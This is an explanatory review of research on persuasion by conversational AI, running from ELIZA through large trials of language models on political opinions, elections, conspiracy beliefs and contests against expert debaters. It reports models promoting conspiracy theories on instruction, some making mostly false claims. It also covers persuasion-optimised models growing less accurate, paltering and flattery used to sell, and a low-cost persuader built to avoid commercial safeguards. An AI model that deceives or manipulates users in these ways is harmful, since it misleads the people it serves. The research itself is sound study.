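# Conversational AI, persuasion and the modelling of users

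## What changes when people talk to computers

A natural-language interface lets people operate a computer by writing or speaking ordinary language instead of using menus, buttons or code. Smart speakers and chatbots such as ChatGPT have one. Most chatbots today run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next and can therefore converse on almost any subject. Some conversations are over in a minute, such as ordering a pizza, an example given in *The conversational user interface* (2020), a short history of the field. Others may go on for months, as when a chatbot coaches someone about their mental health.

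A system that can converse can also argue, answer objections and learn about its user. How much these abilities add to its persuasiveness is an empirical question that matters to advertisers, political campaigns, legislators and the people who use chatbots every day.

A web page's author writes the text before any reader arrives. An advertiser can show different versions of an ad to different audiences, but the ad can't reply to a viewer who objects. A recommendation feed, the stream of posts or videos that a social media company ranks for each user, does respond to the individual. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares such a feed with a chatbot. The feed mainly orders items that already exist, and its information about the user comes from which items they choose. A chatbot receives the user's own account of a worry or a plan, can ask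 for more detail, and writes a new reply.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, contrasts these models with ordinary software. Designers must decide in advance what appears on a screen, whereas a language model can hold an argument back until the conversation has supplied enough information to present it well. This also makes abuse harder to spot. Any inspector can find a pre-ticked box on a checkout page, but manipulative dialogue, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out, can arise on the spot, depend on the earlier conversation and differ from one user to the next.

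### ELIZA and an early arguing machine

People reacted strongly to talking computers long before the computers could argue. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that carried on a typed conversation in English by rearranging the user's own words. It scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one and tried its templates. For the sentence "It seems that you hate me", one template matched "you" followed later by "me" and split the sentence into four parts. A corresponding rule dropped the opening, kept the word between the two pronouns and added a stock phrase. This produced "What makes you think I hate you", although the program had no representation of hatred or of anyone who might feel it.

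Ranking the keywords helped the replies sound perceptive. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", so the program asked who in particular the user was thinking of. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then contained about 50 keywords.

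Weizenbaum's program was so small that it needed a role in which ignorance would seem normal. He had it play a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who lets the patient do most of the talking. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users likewise read intelligence into the program's replies.

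According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and users' reactions surprised him. Some were very hard to convince that the program was not human. In the 1966 paper, he already took this as evidence of how easily a machine can create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment that deserves belief, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there".

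The best-known story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024) trace the story to publications of 1967 and 1976 and accept that she used ELIZA. They are less sure about the "young lady" whose conversation Weizenbaum published as an example. The archive holds different versions of the conversation, with signs of tidying before publication, and she may be a composite of several users.

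Professional enthusiasm also alarmed Weizenbaum. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby saw a future for automated therapy, which Weizenbaum later called "an obscene idea". In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that very short contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a computer with understanding it lacks is now called the ELIZA effect, a term that *The Limits of Computation* also applies to ChatGPT.

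This evidence is anecdotal, since nobody counted how many users reacted this way or for how long. It suggests that a very simple program can make people feel understood, which is relevant to any later claim that people open up to chatbots or trust them. But ELIZA did not argue for any position, and it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Weizenbaum considered a successor that would slowly build a model of the user. If a man said that he was not married and later spoke of his wife, the program might tentatively infer that he was a widower or divorced. Weizenbaum expected that conversations with such a program would often turn into arguments.

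Forty years after ELIZA, it was still difficult to build a system that could persuade people through conversation. Andrews, De Boni and Manandhar (2006), in *Persuasive Argumentation in Human Computer Dialogue*, wanted a system that would persuade people to exercise more, but found neither of the available designs suitable. Systems like those used for telephone bookings stuck to a plan, and their users felt pushed around. Chatbots in ELIZA's tradition let people talk freely, but they kept track of only an utterance or two and changed the subject whenever they couldn't interpret a sentence. The researchers searched the roughly 40,000 patterns of a leading chatbot for a hidden structure that could carry a goal through a conversation, and found none. Understanding a user's counter-argument well enough to judge it was harder still, because it required a great deal of knowledge about the world.

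Two years later, the same group tested a working compromise on a desert-survival exercise, described in *Argumentative Human Computer Dialogue for Automated Persuasion* (Andrews, Manandhar and De Boni, 2008). Participants ranked a few items, such as a knife, a compass and a map, by how useful they would be after a plane crash, and the system tried to change the ranking. A planner worked out which beliefs a participant would have to accept, and in what order, before agreeing that, for example, a flashlight should go above an air map. A chatbot layer handled the conversation and classified each reply as agreement or disagreement. If the participant disagreed, the system looked for another prepared reason for the same point, and dropped the point if it had none left. If the participant agreed, the system added a belief to its record of what that person accepted. This record is an early example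 of a user model.

The researchers found writing patterns by hand tedious and slow. This one scenario took 187 patterns of its own, on top of 3,737 general ones from an existing chatbot. Sixteen people then chatted with two versions of the system, believing that both were human. The full version moved their rankings an average of 1.33 swaps towards its own, out of a possible 10. A version that abandoned each argument at the first disagreement moved them 0.47 swaps away from its own. These results are weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and the full version's conversations ran almost four minutes longer. The negative figure is also puzzling. According to the paper, the system always argued for the exact reverse of the participant's ranking, so nobody should have been able to move further away.

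### The loop that dialogue makes possible

With a language model, nobody has to write the replies in advance. Suppose a homeowner types that she would consider a heat pump, but that her neighbour's is noisy. The system can infer that she has no objection in principle, that noise is the obstacle, and that she probably lives close to other houses. It therefore leaves out the climate and the heating bill and explains how quiet a well-placed unit can be. Her next message shows how she reacted. If she answers that the noise is a side issue and that she cannot afford the installation, the system has evidence that its argument did not address her main objection, which is the cost. It can then discuss grants and loans, and repeat the process with more information about her.

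A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so anything the homeowner has written can affect the next one, even if no programmer planned for it. The software doesn't need a separate step to make the inference.

*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) reduces the cycle to three steps: influence a person, detect the reaction, and adjust the tactics. It describes a headset whose sensors could track a car buyer's pupils and breathing, so that a sales conversation changes subject when the buyer's attention fades while hearing about the sound system. A text chat has far fewer signals to draw on, though what people choose to type may still reveal a good deal. Li and colleagues suspect that conversation ties observation and influence more closely together than a feed does, but they call this a hypothesis about the design of the two technologies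 and have no measurements comparing their effects.

The most obvious advantage of conversation for a persuader is the chance to answer the objection a particular person holds. The writer of a leaflet on heat pumps must guess which doubts readers will have, and either covers them all briefly or misses some. Dialogue also lets a persuader gather information. Jones and Bergen note that a language model can ask questions, store the answers and use free-form remarks that would not fit into the fields of a marketing database.

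Trust may also build up over time. Andrews and colleagues drew on advice from persuasion textbooks that social talk often has to come before argument, because it wins credibility. A chatbot that retains information from earlier sessions could, in principle, make small talk with a user months before trying to persuade them.

Finally, a company can run many AI conversations at once for little money each, while a canvasser can stand at only one door at a time. Jones and Bergen add that a model doesn't face the social and emotional consequences that make a person hesitate to keep defending a weak or immoral position.

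These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't establish how large it is. Jones and Bergen also give reasons to expect very little effect. Language models might do no better than the best messages people already write, and opposing campaigns might cancel out. The loop is equally useful for purposes few would object to, such as helping a tutor find the step a pupil has misunderstood. The cases in the following sections test each supposed advantage.

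### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Rational persuasion does this by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or playing on a weakness.

Deception involves giving someone a false belief, but researchers disagree about whether it has to be deliberate. Jones and Bergen say it does not, partly because it is unclear whether language models have intentions. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can produce the true answer but gives a misleading one when its instructions or rewards favour that. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) counts only deliberate and strategic misinforming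 as deception. A chatbot that invents a court case by mistake therefore deceives its user only under the broader definition. Comparing two figures for how often chatbots deceive people requires checking which definition each one uses.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into three rough families, each of which has counter-examples. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, usually because the influence is hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are not hidden. The second treats manipulation as trickery that leaves a person with a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention fixed on the wrong thing, but charm and peer pressure don't require a trick. The third treats manipulation as a kind of pressure, which fits nagging well but fits badly with a swindler who exerts no pressure.

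The definition above is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, which requires either deception or playing on a weakness. It covers more cases than its rivals, but it doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a savings account, and the reply correctly lists the interest rate, the deposit guarantee and the convenient app but omits the fee for early withdrawal. The customer can examine each of the reasons given, but not a fee they have never heard of. If they come away believing that withdrawals are free, this is deception in Jones and Bergen's sense, even though every sentence was true. If they never think about fees, the case is less clear, and Jones and Bergen concede that the selective use of facts may leave no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

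Much seems to depend on the speaker's apparent role. People expect a salesman or a defence lawyer to present facts selectively, and they discount what they hear accordingly. They do not expect this of an adviser, which is what a chatbot usually looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar observation about exaggerating advantages, which probably works best on a listener who believes the advice is objective.

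Sincere flattery raises a different difficulty. Suppose a student shows a chatbot an essay with a good opening paragraph, and the chatbot praises the paragraph, then recommends a paid subscription. The praise is accurate and open, so it hardly counts as manipulation under theories that define manipulation as trickery or hidden influence. Yet a good opening paragraph is no reason to buy a subscription. If the compliment helps the sale by making the student feel warm and a little indebted, it plays on a weakness and is manipulation under the working definition. It is not manipulation if the student merely enjoys the compliment and weighs the offer on its merits. Two students could therefore read identical words and only one be successfully manipulated, which makes manipulation hard to detect from transcripts.

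The word "sincere" is a problem when applied to software, because it presupposes a belief behind the compliment. A practical alternative is to adapt the idea of strategic deception and compare the system's behaviour under different incentives. For example, a tester could give the system the same essay twice, once when it has something to sell and once when it doesn't. If the praise is noticeably less enthusiastic when there is nothing to sell, the sale was driving it.

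### How researchers measure a change of mind

Researchers can read a chatbot's output to see whether it contains arguments, but whether those arguments change anyone's mind depends on who reads them, what the reader already thought and how long the exchange lasts. Gausen therefore regards randomised trials with human participants as the gold standard.

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which might do nothing or chat about an unrelated subject. People who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't, but random assignment ensures that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. If average agreement is 62 among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 52 in the control group, the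 attitude shift is 10 percentage points.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often express a shift in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation in this invented example is 25 points, a shift of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers can compare with a result from a seven-point questionnaire. Chance always has some effect on the measured shift, but less in larger groups. With 100 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error around the 10-point shift would be about 7 points either way; with 1,000 in each group, it would be about 2.

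The figure's meaning depends on the comparison group. Suppose a third group reads a fixed text arguing the same case and ends up at 56. The chatbot's advantage over no persuasion is still 10 points, but its advantage over the text is only 6, and the smaller number is the relevant one for judging what dialogue adds. Andrews and colleagues compared two versions of their own system, so their trial could not show how either would compare with a fixed text.

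A researcher with twenty outcome measures and several ways of analysing each will usually find something impressive by chance. To rule that out, researchers preregister their studies. Before they collect the data, they publish a plan stating what they will measure, how many people they will recruit and which analysis will count.

Even large preregistered trials have limits. An average shift of 10 points might mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. A shift measured straight after the conversation may have faded a month later, and agreeing with a statement is very different from voting, buying or giving money. Andrews and colleagues measured rankings rather than behaviour because observing a change in behaviour would have taken a long time, and other events in people's lives would have interfered.

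## Which features of a conversation change minds: the experiment with 19 models

The desert-survival trial had sixteen participants and one hand-built program. With language models, researchers can run the same kind of experiment on tens of thousands of people and change one feature of the conversation at a time. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with adults in the United Kingdom, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

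The abstract gives 76,977 participants, whereas Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, writes of more than 42,000 people. Both are correct, because many people took part in more than one of the project's three studies. The studies had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, which adds up to 76,977. Going by their accounts on Prolific, the website through which they signed up, there were 42,357 different people.

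Each participant received one issue, rated three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. A model then argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance, and the participant rated the same statements again. Participants could leave after two turns and still collect the full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Attitudes shifted by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

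### What each lever added

The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows the attitude shift without each change and how many points each change added.

| Change | Attitude shift without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word text it had written | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
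| Choosing the most promising of 12 draft replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected from the trend) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Dialogue made the largest difference. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a conversation added 2.9 points to the 6.1 that a static message achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The 52% matches the points in the table, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1, so the 41% was presumably calculated from a slightly different baseline.

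It is less clear that the chance to answer back produced this advantage, because nine minutes of conversation contain much more argument than 200 words of text. A static message of equal length would have been a stricter comparison. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reports two studies on controversial issues in the United States in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A smaller study can easily miss a difference of three points, so the two results may be compatible. The larger experiment is better evidence that conversations with a chatbot persuade more than short texts do.

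The effect of model size, measured by the computing power used in training, is hard to study in commercial products because each developer trains its models differently. The researchers therefore gave a range of openly available models the same training in conversation. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. They found no reliable trend among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. By the estimates the researchers used, GPT-4.5 had taken over five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about twelve times as much.

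The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a model of the same size. Only OpenAI's post-training differed, and outsiders could not see what the company had changed. According to the trend line, a developer would need more than a hundred times the computing power to gain as much from size alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Scoring draft replies worked much better. To score them, the researchers took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far.

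Suppose a participant objects that a tax on second homes would push up rents. The persuading model drafts twelve replies. One might cite figures on empty houses, and another might tell a story about a young family looking for a home. The scoring model predicts how much each draft would change this participant's view, and the participant sees only the draft with the highest prediction. This process repeats each time the participant replies, but it does not train the persuading model.

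Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a preprint of July 2025 that this method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore build an effective persuader and avoid the safeguards of commercial models. The commercial models gained much less from scoring, possibly because their drafts were more alike and gave the scorer less to choose between.

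The instructions a model received also mattered. The researchers wrote eight sets, most based on theories of political persuasion, and the one that told the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than two well-known techniques: moral reframing, which connects a position to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Both techniques may still work for human persuaders. People might, for example, find sympathetic listening less convincing from a machine.

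Information about the participant added the least. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons. Other versions used these and nine personal details, such as age, education and party, to train the model or score its replies. No version added more than one point. But this only tests information the system has before the conversation. A model without this information could still read what the participant typed and adapt its next reply, so the result is weak evidence about the value of learning from a person's objections as they come up. Other trials of personalisation, covered in a later section, have had mixed results.

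### Facts and their accuracy

Information density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation, is a common factor in several of these results. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude shift. Scoring replies increased the number of claims most in the open models, where it also increased persuasiveness most. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

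GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The evidence that claims cause the persuasion is less direct. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or stay more focused. Still, the pattern appeared across models, instructions and training methods, and was consistent with participants' own reports of how much they had learned. It is hard to reconcile with theories that people mostly reject facts that threaten their political identity. It also led the researchers to suggest that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders, who cannot produce facts nearly as fast. The next section covers experiments that tested this.

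Claims don't have to be true to persuade. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its scores correlated strongly with the fact-checkers'. It scored 81% of claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. OpenAI's updated post-training of GPT-4o, which had added 3.5 points of persuasion, lowered the share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Scoring replies lowered the open models' share by only about 2 percentage points.

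False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large open model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, having more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs short of solid ones and uses doubtful ones instead. If so, developers who aimed only to make a model persuasive would also make it less accurate, even if they didn't intend to.

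To see how much someone might shift opinions by using every method together, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims each, four times the usual number, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

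The researchers asked some participants for their opinions again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to between three and four. That is a considerable effect for a single conversation of a few minutes, but a campaign that quoted only the immediate figure would be claiming more than twice the lasting effect.

The participants were not a representative sample of the British public, although weighting the results by age, sex and education made little difference. All of them received a fee, so the experiment did not test whether people would hold such conversations unpaid.

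### Elections in three countries

Many of the 707 positions concerned policies that participants may not have thought much about. Candidates for national office are a harder test of persuasion, because voters already know a good deal about them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, appeared in Nature in the same month that the British experiments were published.

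In the American trial, over 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the model had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. Researchers assigned the candidate at random, so some people talked to a chatbot that agreed with them and others to one that did not. More than 5,800 people took part in the candidate trials across the United States, Canada and Poland, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in Science. Another 500 discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

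In the American trial, Lin and colleagues found that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot had a clearly smaller effect on Harris supporters. The chatbots were generally particularly effective with people who initially opposed the candidate, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, close to the proportion in the British experiments.

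Lin and colleagues say the effects on candidate preference were larger than those researchers typically observe from video advertisements. They based this comparison on earlier advertising research, not on a comparable group shown advertisements in the same trial. The conditions also favoured the chatbot, because participants had agreed to a conversation and had to answer its messages, while viewers can ignore an advertisement. However, participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users would be. The Science commentary calls the models in both projects effective persuaders, though not extraordinary ones.

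Even the shift of nearly four points among Trump supporters is less than half the average in the British experiments. Differences in the questions and the length of the conversations may account for some of the gap. Another likely reason is that most Americans had heard a great deal about Harris and Trump by late 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. If chatbots persuade mainly by giving people new information, they should be less persuasive on a subject that has been in the news for years.

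Facts seem to have mattered in the election trials too, where arguments based on them were more effective than discussion of the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* But the models made some inaccurate claims even though they were instructed to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai warn that such errors can be more common on some subjects than on others, because a model may have better information about some of them. A campaign chatbot could therefore treat voters unequally even if nobody designed it to.

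### Does dialogue favour the truth?

If people respond to evidence, a true conclusion might be easier to argue for, since there should be more and better evidence for it. A 2024 experiment seemed encouraging. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. *Generative AI as a tool for truth* (Bonnefon and Bago, 2024) reports that their belief fell by 20% on average and stayed down for at least two months. The conversations also weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories, according to Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to engage people about conspiracy beliefs*.

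In these conversations, users described the theory in their own words and rated how strongly they believed it, and the model then answered point by point. Few people know enough about a particular theory to answer it in such detail. A friend may be sure that the moon landings took place but unable to explain the shadows in a photograph. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello gives this as the reason for using AI, which has learned from books, research articles, official investigations and the internet.

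The model in the 2024 experiment always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the experiment could not show whether being right had helped it persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore had models argue both sides in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

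The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a research organisation, had retrained to refuse almost nothing. Belief rose by 13.7 points among people whose chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points among those whose chatbot argued against it. There was no control group, so these figures only compare belief before and after the conversation. But people were assigned at random, so the gap of about 26 points between the groups is sound evidence of persuasion. The results were almost the same for the standard version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, where belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

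On average, the better-supported side had no advantage, but it did produce complete changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. All of these results need caution because the theories were not equally doubtful, ranging from the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job to the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The experiments compare weakly and strongly supported conclusions on average, which is not quite the same as comparing falsehood with truth.

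Costello and colleagues next told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It could still argue against conspiracy theories as effectively, but it became much less effective at promoting them, for two reasons. First, the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Second, when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as that of the standard version without the truth requirement. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment separately and describe its results as exploratory, so these results deserve somewhat less confidence than those of the other experiments.

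The instruction did not remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead people with true statements, like the savings-account reply that left out the withdrawal fee. Researchers call this paltering, and it seems to be quite effective. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations that had the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as in the full set.

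For the fourth experiment, the researchers used four of the most capable models at the time, all with their developers' normal safeguards. The table shows what happened when the models were instructed to promote a conspiracy theory. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
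| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly defied its instructions, arguing against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refusing in another 15.6%, so the people it talked to became more sceptical. The other three companies' models complied, which suggests that developers have to build in this resistance deliberately. Of those three, Claude made the smallest share of false claims but produced the largest average rise in belief, which fits the British finding that a persuader doesn't need falsehoods. With a few hundred people per model, though, the ranking of the three could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

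People could not reliably tell from the conversation that the chatbot was misleading them. In the experiment with the retrained GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it argued against them. When Costello and colleagues combined the conversations from all four experiments in which models had followed their instructions, ratings were somewhat higher for chatbots that argued against the theories. Neither difference was large enough to serve as a warning. People who said they trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age and political identification made no reliable difference.

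Corrections worked well. Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory read a notice that it might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief ended up lower than before either conversation, by 5.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. The conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes, dealt with the exact claims the person had heard and followed an admission that the first chatbot had been deceptive. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home would rarely have any of these advantages.

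The advantage for the truth was clearest when the fourth experiment measured what people would say in public rather than what they believed. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Chatbots that promoted theories had much less influence. Claude and Grok raised the proportion willing to share a supportive post by 8 or 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini had no clear effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake. The posts were never published, for ethical reasons, so the figures describe only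 what people said they would share.

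## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The 19-model experiment compared the models with short texts and with one another, so it could only suggest that chatbots might outdo skilled people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised in November) tested this directly in four preregistered experiments. These included 18,978 conversations in which a person or an AI system tried to influence one of 6,923 participants.

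Like the 19-model experiment, the first three experiments measured opinions before and after a typed conversation. The opinions concerned ten British policy positions, such as returning the Parthenon Marbles or raising the state pension age. This time, a website matched each participant at random with a human or an AI persuader, without revealing which. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to rely on information, the approach that had worked best before. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

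### The human persuaders

The researchers recruited 132 ordinary people from Prolific, who had no preparation. To find untrained people who were naturally persuasive, they also held a tournament before the main experiment. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, and the best performers in each round advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

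The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, and the other groups had to argue for the same ones. The third experiment brought in 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

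The four best performers in each of these expert groups won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how close they came to AI's persuasive effect. The bonus was £15 for matching it, and the debaters averaged £8.50.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
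| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

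AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the position, and somewhat larger among those who knew little about the issue. In the first two experiments, slightly more participants dropped out when their partner was human, but AI still led when the analysis corrected for this in the way least favourable to AI.

No individual persuader clearly beat AI either. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few for a precise score, so the method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 people scored significantly above AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as AI.

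For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved opinion, and what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

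### Speed, length and facts

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. AI's replies averaged 294 words, more than five times as many, and arrived in under a second. The ratio of total words per conversation was probably even higher, since debaters took longer to reply and so could fit fewer replies into 14 minutes.

The second experiment therefore included a slowed-down AI, with targets of 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds. The delay was easy to program, but models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the word limit every day. The next day's limit was (E − pM)/(1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. A model that had averaged 60 words halfway through data collection would get a limit of 42, which would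 bring its final average to 51.

The slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of just under two points either way. Full-speed AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed-down version. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) points out that the tie required both coaching the humans and slowing the AI. Slowing the AI made most of the difference, because coaching was worth only about a point.

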